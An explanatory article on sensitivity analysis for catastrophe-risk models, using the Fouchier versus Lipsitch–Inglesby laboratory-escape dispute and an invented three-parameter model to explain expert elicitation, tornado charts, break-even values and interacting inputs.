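# Sensitivity analysis of catastrophe-risk models with disputed parameters

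## What a catastrophe-risk model computes and what experts dispute in it

A catastrophe-risk model estimates the probability of a very large disaster, or the number of people it would kill, from quantities that are easier to estimate. Researchers and governments use such models for nuclear war, pandemics, earthquakes, climate change and artificial intelligence. Many of the inputs are matters of expert opinion, and the opinions are far apart. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and specialists differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of existential risk from AI, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Specialists also disagree widely about how many people would starve after a nuclear war. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, and analysts use it to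 find out which of these disagreements determine what people should do and which barely affect it.

### Why counting fails

Frequent hazards need little modelling. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. This method doesn't work for human extinction, which has never happened and so has no relative frequency, as Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*.

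Lesser catastrophes have happened, but too rarely for a count of them to give a reliable estimate of the risk. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of asteroids of a certain size that strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no strike, and an analyst who simply counted would then put the risk at zero. An empty record only limits how high the rate could be. By a standard statistical rule, n years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual rate as high as 3/n. The record is also biased by what Beard and his co-authors call the anthropic shadow. If a past disaster had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to record it, so the history that survivors can observe understates the risk.

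Modellers have two common ways round the missing record. One is to assume that death tolls follow a fixed mathematical curve, such as a power law, and to read the chance of an enormous event off the record of smaller ones. The other is to break the catastrophe into steps that have some precedent and to multiply their conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

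Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war growing out of a Cuban-type missile crisis by multiplying four probabilities. The arithmetic is transparent, but the inputs may be subjective. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's unaided opinion.

### From inputs to an output

A model, as the UK's Government Analysis Function defines it in *The AQuA Book* (2025), is a tool for studying part of the real world, and it often turns input data and assumptions into numerical estimates. In symbols,

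Y = f(X₁, ..., Xₖ)

where the Xs are the inputs, f is the rule that combines them and Y is the output. In catastrophe work Y is usually a probability, or a probability multiplied by a severity, which gives an expected number of deaths.

The rule f may be a climate simulation that runs for weeks, or it may fit on one line. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a one-line rule, starting from an earlier estimate that accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic in any year. It multiplies this by 2 to include deliberate misuse, on the view that misuse is about as serious a risk as accident, and by 4 to include the rest of the world, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Each factor is open to challenge, and the factor of 4 also depends on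 laboratories elsewhere being as safe as American ones.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on transmissible influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, a figure quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such work. In 2015, Ron Fouchier challenged the estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He applied the same chain of steps to his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and included the safety measures in force there. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) contested almost every step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

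| Step | Fouchier | Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of laboratory infections | under 1 in 70,000 per worker per year | at least 0.2% per laboratory per year |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | divide by 10 | some allowance, but 10 is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | multiply by 0.35 | for many pathogens, already in the 0.2% |
| Prompt antiviral drugs | multiply by 0.2 | for many pathogens, already in the 0.2% |
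| Chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak, before safeguards | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | divide by 100 | divide by 5 to 8 at best, by nothing if the infection goes unnoticed |
| Quarantine | divide by 100 | no data support 100 |
| Ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | divide by 2 | a modest reduction |

Fouchier estimated less than one escape with onward spread in 33 billion years for a laboratory with ten staff. Beard and colleagues put the gap between the two sides' estimates at a factor of more than ten million. The gap comes from several differences multiplied together rather than from one extreme number. Fouchier's reductions together account for a factor of nearly three million, and his lower starting rate accounts for another factor of about fourteen.

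### Four kinds of disagreement

The quarantine factor in that table is a disputed parameter, an input whose value informed experts disagree on and existing evidence does not settle. Fouchier uses 100 because a quarantined worker meets at most one person instead of about a hundred. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that value because quarantine does nothing about an infection that nobody has noticed.

Other inputs are unmeasured rather than disputed. Fouchier took his infection rate from records covering 2,044 laboratory-years, and the published report does not break these down by level of biological containment. The missing breakdown affects the rate, but nobody has a competing theory about it, and someone with access to the files could quickly supply it. The distinction matters because an unmeasured input calls for a measurement, while more data of the same sort may not settle a disputed one.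 A disputed input can still become a measured one, for example through a good trial of quarantine.

A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the model, such as which steps it contains or how they combine. Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection concerns the structure of Fouchier's model. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved infectious material out of the high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing that it was harmless, or at least free of a dangerous strain. The people put at risk worked elsewhere, without the source laboratory's vaccines, drugs and sealed cabinets. Fouchier's chain has no branch for such an event, and changing the values of its parameters would not add one.

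The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes similar distinctions in NUREG-1855, its guidance on reactor risk. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of inputs such as failure rates. Model uncertainty arises when there are several possible approaches and none is clearly more correct, for instance in deciding whether a cooling system needs one pump or two. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the model leaves out, knowingly or not. The NRC acknowledges that there is arguably no precise boundary between parameter and model uncertainty, but it treats them differently. Analysts express parameter uncertainty as a probability distribution. For model uncertainty, they typically rerun the calculation under another assumption and see whether the decision changes.

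Experts also disagree about values, meaning what people ought to want or how cautious they ought to be. Lipsitch and Inglesby are partly making a value judgement when they object that an unsupported factor of 10 violates the rules of caution for high-consequence hazards. Weighing the benefits of the research against a small chance of a pandemic also requires a value judgement. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists disagreement over how to value outcomes separately from disagreement over models and over probability distributions. Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. For example, Fouchier calls his figures conservative and his critics call them the opposite. Calling a figure conservative combines an estimate with a view about which way it is better to err.

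### How wide the answer is, and what makes it wide

Once the inputs have ranges instead of single values, the output has a range too. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis. In uncertainty analysis, the analyst runs the model many times with different values of the uncertain inputs and describes the spread of results. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst works out which inputs are responsible for that spread, and may find, for example, that one input accounts for 70% of the uncertainty. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on how far a result moves, which is uncertainty analysis in the paper's terms.

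An uncertainty analysis of the influenza dispute would show that the answer spans seven orders of magnitude, which is not much help to a regulator. A sensitivity analysis would show which disagreement to investigate first. There is some reason to expect that only a few disagreements matter much, because *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that very often only a few inputs significantly influence a given output.

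Both analyses cover only what the analyst chose to vary. Saltelli and colleagues stress that any assumption held fixed stays unexplored. For example, varying every number in Fouchier's chain across its full range would reveal nothing about accidents in other buildings. An analysis can also vary structural choices, which Razavi and colleagues count as possible inputs, but only if the analyst includes them.

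This spread reflects differences in knowledge and opinion, not chance. Even someone who knew every infection rate perfectly could not say whether an accident will happen next year. The NRC calls that irreducible randomness aleatory uncertainty, and a risk model already expresses it as probabilities. A sensitivity analysis divides up the remaining uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether those probabilities are right.

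### Mean and median

People often want one number to summarize a spread of answers, and in this field the choice of number can matter as much as the data. The median is the value with half the answers on either side, and the mean is the ordinary average. The two are equal when the spread is symmetrical but differ when it is skewed, with most answers low and a long tail of high ones.

Estimates of a small probability are almost bound to skew upward. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An answer could be at most 5 points below that median but up to 95 points above it. Estimates of inputs with no upper limit can spread even further. For the model in *Toward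 Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would raise each input. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

Multiplication stretches the tail, since a few high inputs that coincide give a very high product. A common description of the result is the lognormal distribution, in which ten times the median is as credible as a tenth of it. For this distribution

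mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If 90% of the weight lies within a factor of 10 of the median on either side, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If it lies within a factor of 100, the mean is about 50 times the median. (The formula serves only while the values stay well below 1, as probabilities must.)

For a decision about expected deaths, the mean is normally the right figure. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their mean estimate is 5.05%. Many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines use the mean for comparison. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where evidence is thinnest and one expert can change it a lot. The median is less sensitive to extreme estimates, but it ignores how bad the tail is. Rowe and Beard discuss an estimate that put the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United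 States and Russia at 0.001% to 7% a year, with 90% confidence. They argue, correctly given how the mean is calculated, that an upper bound of 7% is itself a reason for attention, even though policymakers may dismiss so wide a range as ignorance.

Combining medians can also mislead, a problem that Beard and colleagues raise about surveys. Suppose three experts give the first step of a chain probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second step 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25 for the whole chain. But multiplying each expert's own two probabilities gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09.

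### A small invented model

Real models carry too much detail to show a method cleanly, so the methods need a toy. Its output R is the expected share of humanity killed this century by one kind of catastrophe:

R = a × b × c

| Parameter | Meaning | Base value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | chance of a trigger this century | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| b | chance that the trigger escalates | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
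| c | share of humanity killed if it does | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 |

All these numbers are invented and are not estimates of any actual hazard. Each parameter's range is its defensible range, meaning the values that imaginary qualified experts would defend with reasons. The base case is the model run with every parameter at its central value, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015.

In a world of eight billion people, 0.0015 corresponds to 12 million expected deaths, although neither outcome in the model has that death toll. In the base case, there is a 3% chance that 400 million people die during the century and a 97% chance that nobody does. The form of the model is also a simplification, with one trigger, one route to disaster and the same death toll for every escalation.

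A proposed protective programme is worth its cost if R exceeds 0.003, a threshold that is also invented. The threshold stands in for what the programme costs, how well it works and how much people value the lives it would save, so it includes a value judgement as well as facts. In the base case, R is half the threshold, so the model implies that the programme is not worth its cost.

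## Listing the disputed assumptions and setting their ranges

In a real model, the analyst has to set the ranges, which were given in the invented model. The choice of ranges largely determines which disagreements look important. The analyst first lists every input, then finds out who disputes each one and on what evidence before setting its range.

### Listing the inputs

Parameters with symbols are easy to list, but assumptions the modeller fixed without comment while writing the formula are harder to notice. Razavi and colleagues count starting conditions, constraints and structural choices as inputs. The unstated choices in R = a × b × c include a single death toll for every escalation and a cut-off at the end of the century. A branch missing from the model, such as accidents in other buildings in Fouchier's chain, is also an input, with its probability set to zero.

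It helps to list the assumptions in the order the scenario would happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks that use AI. It covers how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

Next to each input, the analyst writes the model's value, who objects to it and what evidence there is. Part of the list for Fouchier's model might look like this:

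| Input | Value in the model | Who disputes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infections | under 1 in 70,000 per worker per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby: at least 0.2% per laboratory per year | records of 2,044 laboratory-years, with no breakdown by containment level |
| Quarantine | divides the risk by 100 | Lipsitch and Inglesby: no data support 100 | one contact instead of about a hundred, if someone notices the infection |
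| Site of the accident | always the source laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Number of staff | 10 | nobody | the laboratory can count them |

The two infection rates in this list are in different units, so the analyst has to multiply Fouchier's by the number of staff before comparing them. The site of the accident needs a new branch instead of a range. An undisputed input may still need a range if nobody has measured it well.

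### Where ranges come from

The quickest source of a range is a flat rule, such as moving every input 20% up and 20% down. In the invented model this moves R between 0.0012 and 0.0018, whichever parameter the analyst picks. The tie comes from multiplication, since raising any factor of a product by 20% raises the product by 20%. More generally, a small percentage change in an input X changes the output Y by about E times that percentage, where

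E = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

E depends only on the formula and the base case, so the result doesn't reflect what experts think. If the formula had c² in place of c, the flat rule would change R by −36% to +44% and rank c first, even if every expert agreed on its value. The results differ when each parameter varies over its defensible range. Parameter a then moves R only between 0.001 and 0.002, while b moves it between 0.0003 and 0.0075.

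For Fouchier's quarantine factor, the flat rule would try values from 80 to 120 and never reach 1, the value that applies when nobody notices the infection. Razavi and colleagues warn that step size can profoundly affect the results and that analysts generally overlook this. A flat rule is still useful for finding mistakes in the model. Saltelli and colleagues point out that a strong response to a supposedly irrelevant input may reveal a coding error.

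Published values are a better source, because each comes with a method that other people can check. But a published interval often covers only the sampling error in one dataset, and a group that publishes a lot can make a field look more united than it is. The range of published values may also be too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which found that only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven forecasts classed as best cases were higher than the actual toll, so an analyst who used one as a lower limit would usually have set the limit too high.

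The remaining option is to ask experts directly about the quantity the model needs. This takes weeks and produces opinions, but when a parameter is disputed, the analyst is trying to map opinions. A reasonable approach is to start from published values and ask experts only about the inputs on which the literature is thin or split.

### The IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation means collecting expert estimates by a fixed procedure that others can inspect and repeat. One such procedure is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, trace it to biosecurity work for the Australian government, and Murray and colleagues now use it for AI risk. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it by email on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The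 answers to nearly all of them were known within months.

The analyst begins by recruiting a varied panel. Eminence is a poor predictor of accuracy. Among the 76 people who answered the reef questions, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted it. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 who finished. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 12 people per group because some will drop out. For a disputed parameter, the panel also needs people from each side.

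In the investigate step, each expert works alone and answers four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Since the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert the answers to a common level, usually 80%. With best estimate B, lowest value L, highest value H and stated confidence C, the converted limits are

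lower = B − (B − L) × (80/C)

upper = B + (H − B) × (80/C)

Suppose an expert estimates the invented model's parameter b, the chance of escalation, with a low of 0.04, a high of 0.3 and a best guess of 0.1, and is 60% confident in that range. Stretching the range to an 80% interval gives 0.02 to about 0.37. The formula can produce impossible values, such as a probability below zero, which Hemming and colleagues cut off. For a parameter that ranges over factors of ten, stretching the range on a logarithmic scale avoids negative values.

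In the discuss step, a facilitator circulates the answers without names and the experts compare their reasons. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree. When the reef groups discussed the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, where the true figure was 0.14, a participant realized that they had written 60 when they meant 0.6. Another had been wrong about where the reef was.

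The experts then estimate again in private, and the analyst combines the second answers mathematically. Hemming and colleagues averaged the lower limits, the best estimates and the upper limits separately. When experts disagree, this can produce a range that none of them believes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11, which average to 5 to 6. Whatever pooling rule the analyst chooses, a sensitivity analysis also needs the individual answers, because the average hides the dispute.

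In the reef study, the groups' 80% intervals typically contained the truth for 69% of questions in the first round and 77% in the second. The second-round figure is close to the target, but the study had no control group, so the gain may have come from having a second try and not from the discussion. Participants typically changed only three of their best estimates. The four questions also leave "best estimate" undefined, so an expert might give a mean, a median or a most likely value.

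Little evidence supports IDEA's practice of asking for the limits first, which is meant to keep experts from anchoring on their best estimate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested the order in three experiments with 550 members of the public, reported in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. It made no significant difference to the accuracy of best estimates in eight of nine comparisons, and it didn't affect how often the intervals contained the true value.

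### Overconfident intervals

The reef groups did unusually well. Experts' intervals are usually too narrow, which is the most serious weakness of elicited ranges. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians and other specialists for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing various COVID-19 outcomes at the end of the year. For UK deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. Their median estimate was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Even on their best question, only 57% of the ranges contained the outcome.

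The problem extends beyond one pandemic. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 expert forecasts from 49 studies and found that the true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions. Training may not fix the problem. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* reports that no individual expert on panels in three African countries was statistically accurate, although the researchers had offered training sessions.

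Asking for intervals at a lower confidence level helps somewhat. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) points out that people who know about the bias towards narrow intervals may already have allowed for it, which makes it harder to correct their intervals by widening them afterwards. It proposes starting with the procedure that produces the narrow interval and widening the result.

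Overconfidence seems to vary a lot from question to question. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, which Nane and Cooke use as an example, differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. So a whole panel can be badly wrong about one parameter and fine on the next. This could change the parameters' order of importance, which might stay the same if every range were too narrow by the same proportion. A sensible check is to widen each range in turn, for instance by doubling its width on a logarithmic scale, and see whether the order changes.

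### Mistakes in assembling the ranges

Ranges that are each well estimated can still mislead as a set, most often because their limits mean different things. Suppose experts are equally uncertain about b and c, and their 90% intervals reach a factor of 5 either side of the central value. If the analyst uses that interval for b but asks for outer limits on c, with only a 1-in-500 chance of missing the truth, the range for c will reach a factor of about 20 either way (assuming a lognormal distribution). Parameter c will then look far more important than b only because the analyst asked for wider limits. Converting all the ranges to one confidence level removes most of this error, but the simple conversion above is approximate. It multiplies the width by 1.8 when going from 50% to 90%, while a normal distribution needs 2.4.

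Another mistake is to treat the span of the experts' best guesses as the whole uncertainty. Three experts who all put b at 0.1 have a span of zero, yet each may think that anything from 0.03 to 0.3 is plausible. Their agreement also doesn't show that they are right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, based on 40 panels. The errors in the experts' point forecasts also had very fat tails, with a few so large that the average error kept growing as Cooke added forecasts. The range should therefore include each expert's own uncertainty as well as the differences between experts.

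A single stray answer can instead make a range much too wide. If the reef participant had not corrected 60 to 0.6, the mistake would have stretched the range of best guesses. But an analyst has to ask for the reason behind an outlying value before discarding it, since a lone dissenter may have seen something that the rest missed.

Some errors arise only when an analyst combines parameters. One expert might count minor clashes as escalation and so give b = 0.5 and c = 0.01, while another counts only all-out war and gives b = 0.02 and c = 0.25. They differ 25-fold on both parameters, yet with a = 0.3 both get R = 0.0015. Combining the two high values gives 0.0375, which is 25 times what either of them believes. A similar error is possible in the influenza dispute. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate already allows for vaccines and antiviral drugs, multiplying it by Fouchier's factors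 for the same two safeguards would count them twice and make the estimated risk about 14 times too low. Analysts can avoid such errors by keeping each expert's answers together and recording what each number includes. Mixing values from different experts is legitimate when the reasons behind them are unconnected, because one expert may be right about b and another about c.

Analysts who can't reach an expert sometimes infer that person's view from papers on a different question. Recchia and colleagues put the COVID-19 death rate by the end of 2020 at about 4.6 per thousand infections worldwide but 11.8 per thousand in the UK, which has an older population. Analysts can't treat an epidemiologist's paper on one of these rates as a statement about the other. If a conversion is unavoidable, the analyst should send the result to the expert for correction or label it as the analyst's own inference.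 Even direct questions can be ambiguous, as two of the reef questions were, although the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the questions for clarity.

### Deciding which values are defensible

To judge whether a value is defensible, an analyst can require four things of it before letting it set the end of a range:

1. Someone who knows the subject holds it, for the quantity exactly as the model defines it.
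2. That person gives a reason, based on evidence or a mechanism, that other experts can check.
3. The value fits the historical record and the same person's values for the other inputs.
4. The person still holds it after hearing the best objection.

"Someone who knows the subject" should not require much expertise. Under IDEA, anyone who knows enough to understand the questions can take part, and the reef results support judging people's reasons more strictly than their credentials.

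Fouchier's quarantine factor shows the test at work. A qualified person holds the value and gives a reason for it, but the objection about unnoticed infections is strong. If a share u of infections goes unnoticed and quarantine does nothing about those, the share of the risk that remains is

u + (1 − u)/100

Quarantine divides the risk by only about 9 if 10% of infections go unnoticed, and by about 50 if 1% do. Defending a factor of 100 therefore requires arguing that practically no infection escapes notice. This makes the dispute about the share of infections that go unnoticed, which researchers could investigate.

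One objection to this test is that whoever applies it is choosing the result. In the invented model, an analyst who dislikes the protective programme could declare values of b above 0.15 indefensible. Varying b alone would then never raise R above 0.00225, which is below the threshold of 0.003. Saltelli and colleagues, citing the economist Edward Leamer, describe how modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a convenient output. An analyst who wants the answer to look unknowable can also inflate the ranges.

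The objection is correct, but it applies to every way of setting ranges. Someone also has to choose the 20% in a flat rule and decide which papers count in a literature search. Saltelli and colleagues recommend auditing a model for ranges that look inflated or deflated. The analyst can make that audit possible by fixing the ranges before running the model, asking people on each side of the dispute to review them, and publishing every rejected value with the reason for rejecting it. The analyst should then rerun the model with the rejected values restored. If the recommendation changes, the decision to exclude them belongs on the list of disputed assumptions.

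## Varying one assumption at a time and finding where the decision changes

Once every parameter has a range, the simplest analysis is to move one parameter from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others at their base values, then repeat this for each parameter. This is called one-at-a-time analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that most people outside the specialty take "sensitivity analysis" to mean only this method.

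Porter, Field and Milner (2012), in *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree*, give the recipe they used on a model of earthquake losses in California. The analyst runs the model once at the base case, then twice for each parameter, at its low value and its high value. A model with k parameters therefore needs 2k + 1 runs. The gap between a parameter's two results is its swing. The invented model, R = a × b × c, needs seven runs:

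| Parameter moved | R at its low value | R at its high value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, chance of escalation (0.02 to 0.5) | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0072 |
| c, share of humanity killed (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0072 |
| a, chance of a trigger (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

In a world of eight billion people, varying a across its disputed range changes expected deaths by 8 million, and varying b or c alone changes them by about 58 million.

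### Tornado charts

A tornado chart shows this table as a graph. Each parameter has a horizontal bar running from its lowest result to its highest, and a vertical line marks the base case. The bars are sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) recommends the chart for separating the inputs that need a manager's attention from those a manager can ignore.

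On a linear axis, the bars for b and c extend 0.0012 to the left of the base case and 0.006 to the right, although both ranges extend a factor of 5 either way. A logarithmic axis makes the bars symmetrical and is easier to read when experts differ by factors of ten, but the length of a bar then measures a ratio instead of a number of deaths.

A bar drawn from two runs doesn't show what happens between them. Suppose an epidemic model includes the germ's lethality. A mild germ kills few people, and a very deadly one may kill its hosts before they infect many others, so the death toll could peak in the middle of the range. Both ends would then give fewer deaths than the base case, and the bar would lie entirely on one side of the base-case line. Cook, Dhankhar and Cook, in *THE CE STAR*, say that tornado charts handle this situation badly. The remedy is to run several intermediate values and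 plot the output as a curve. Spider charts do this for all the parameters at once, but Kozlova and Yeomans object that they move every input by the same percentages, which rarely reflects realistic ranges.

Some inputs have no low or high end. Many choices in the California model are between rival scientific formulas, such as four published ways of predicting how hard the ground shakes. An analyst can still draw a bar by running every option and plotting the lowest and highest results. Porter, Field and Milner (2017) later tried a probabilistic method alongside the tornado chart on the model's successor, and judged in *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique* that the probabilistic method seemed better suited to unordered choices.

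### Break-even values

The chart ranks disagreements by how much they change R, but someone deciding whether to fund the protective programme only needs to know whether R exceeds 0.003. A parameter's break-even value is the value at which the recommended decision changes. At that value, the options have the same expected value and the decision maker should be indifferent between them, according to TreeAge's software manual *Single Outcome Sensitivity Analysis*.

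To find the break-even value of b, the analyst sets R to the threshold, keeps a and c at their base values and solves:

b = 0.003 / (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.2

The same calculation gives break-even values of 0.1 for c and 0.6 for a. Each is double the base value, because R is a simple product and its base-case value is half the threshold. The break-even values of b and c lie inside their defensible ranges, so either dispute can reverse the decision by itself. No qualified expert puts a above 0.4, so the dispute over a cannot reverse it alone. If a model is too complicated to solve on paper, the analyst tries successive values until the recommendation changes.

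A break-even value also makes the experts' task easier. With a and c at their base values, estimates of 0.02 and 0.15 for b differ more than sevenfold, but both imply that the programme is not worth its cost. The analyst only needs to ask whether b is above 0.2, which experts may be able to answer without agreeing on a number.

A long bar can therefore matter less to a decision than a short one. Suppose b ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 and c from 0.04 to 0.11. Varying b would move R from 0.00015 to 0.0027, and varying c would move it from 0.0012 to 0.0033. The bar for b is longer, but all of it lies below the threshold, so finding the exact value of b would not change the decision. Research on c might reverse the decision, because the bar for c crosses the threshold. The length of the bar still matters to someone who wants the death toll itself, for instance to decide how much food to store.

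How much a dispute matters also depends on how close the base case is to the threshold. *Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses*, a lecture on health economics, gives an example in which prevention costs just over a $50,000 limit per year of healthy life, so even small disagreements could change the result. The threshold may also be in dispute. If the protective programme cost twice as much and the threshold rose to 0.006, b would have to reach 0.4 and c 0.2. The break-even value of a would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

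### Combinations that no bar shows

R ranges from 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00004 with all three parameters at their lowest values to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05 with all three at their highest. That is a factor of 1,250, the product of the parameters' separate factors of 2, 25 and 25. The longest bars, which each vary only one parameter, run from 0.0003 to 0.0075.

Some analysts nevertheless treat the range between the lowest and highest ends of the bars as the whole uncertainty in the output. Saltelli and colleagues found this practice in their review of published papers and objected that it ignores what happens when several inputs are extreme together. In the invented model, the practice would understate the highest possible R almost sevenfold.

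The reason is that the inputs interact. The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of sensitivity methods defines two inputs as interacting when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. Raising b to 0.5 adds 0.006 to R, and so does raising c to 0.25. Raising both adds 0.036, three times the sum of the separate effects.

When parameters interact, varying them one at a time can miss a change in the decision. If the threshold were 0.008, no bar in the tornado chart would reach it, but b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, both well inside their ranges, together give R = 0.009. An analyst with only the chart would wrongly conclude that the decision holds across the ranges.

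The influenza dispute has the same structure. A regulator might permit the work if an escape with onward spread were rarer than once in a million years. Fouchier's estimate, less than one in 33 billion years, would have to be 33,000 times too low to change that decision. Removing either of his two largest reductions, each a factor of 100, still leaves an escape only once in 330 million years, so no single dispute appears to change the decision. But removing all the reductions and using his critics' infection rate gives about one escape in 800 years, which is far above the regulator's limit.

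Extreme combinations are possible but can be very unlikely. If each of the three parameters independently had a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit, all three would do so only once in 8,000 cases. Some combinations may also be incoherent. The two experts who define escalation differently both get R = 0.0015, but the top of the bar for b combines one expert's value of 0.5 with the base value of c, which gives R = 0.0075, five times either expert's estimate. One-at-a-time analysis can therefore overstate a dispute when the inputs depend on each other, as well as understate the total range.

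### The sphere inside the cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue against varying one parameter at a time. If each parameter is rescaled so that its range has length 1 and the base case sits in the middle, the possible combinations of three parameters fill a cube. One-at-a-time analysis tests the centre of the cube and the middle of each of its six faces. All these points lie in or on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. The corners, where all the parameters are extreme together, lie outside it.

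The sphere fills 52% of the cube, which doesn't sound too bad, but its share collapses as parameters are added. For an even number of parameters k, the share is

(π/4)^(k/2) / (k/2)!

With two parameters, the tested points lie within a circle that fills 79% of the square of possible combinations. With ten, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so more than 99.7% of the possible combinations lie further from the base case than any point the analyst tested. Even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the tested points lie only on lines through the centre of the sphere.

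The corners still matter even if the middle of each range is more likely than its ends, as experts usually think. If ten independent parameters each follow a bell curve with 90% of its weight inside the range, only about 1% of the combined probability lies inside the sphere, because with that many inputs, some are very likely to be far from their central values.

A better reply is that volume doesn't measure what an analyst has learned, since any finite set of test points has zero volume, however well it is spread. If the model is a plain sum of its inputs, 21 runs with ten parameters are enough to work out the result for every combination of the values tested. The geometry shows how much room there is for surprises, but the formula determines whether there are any, and a model that multiplies its inputs does produce them.

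### When one at a time is enough

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis in 34% of them. Kozlova and Yeomans found it in 66% of 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing flexibility in investment projects. Researchers use one-at-a-time analysis partly out of habit, but it also has advantages.

Varying one assumption at a time takes few model runs. Ten parameters need 21 runs, while a grid with three values of each needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If each run takes a week, the 21 runs take about five months and the grid takes more than a thousand years, although there are less exhaustive ways to vary all the parameters together. The results are also easy to explain, because when only one input has changed, the change in the output must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues add two other reasons modellers use the method. Modellers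 trust their base case and don't like to stray far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Saltelli and colleagues see the crashes as a reason to change many inputs, since this exposes errors in the model.

Varying one parameter at a time is sufficient for an additive model, in which the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one parameter. The expected deaths from several unrelated hazards might take this form. Moving a parameter across its range then changes the output by the same amount, whatever values the other parameters have. Two runs per parameter describe the whole model if the terms are linear, but curved terms require more.

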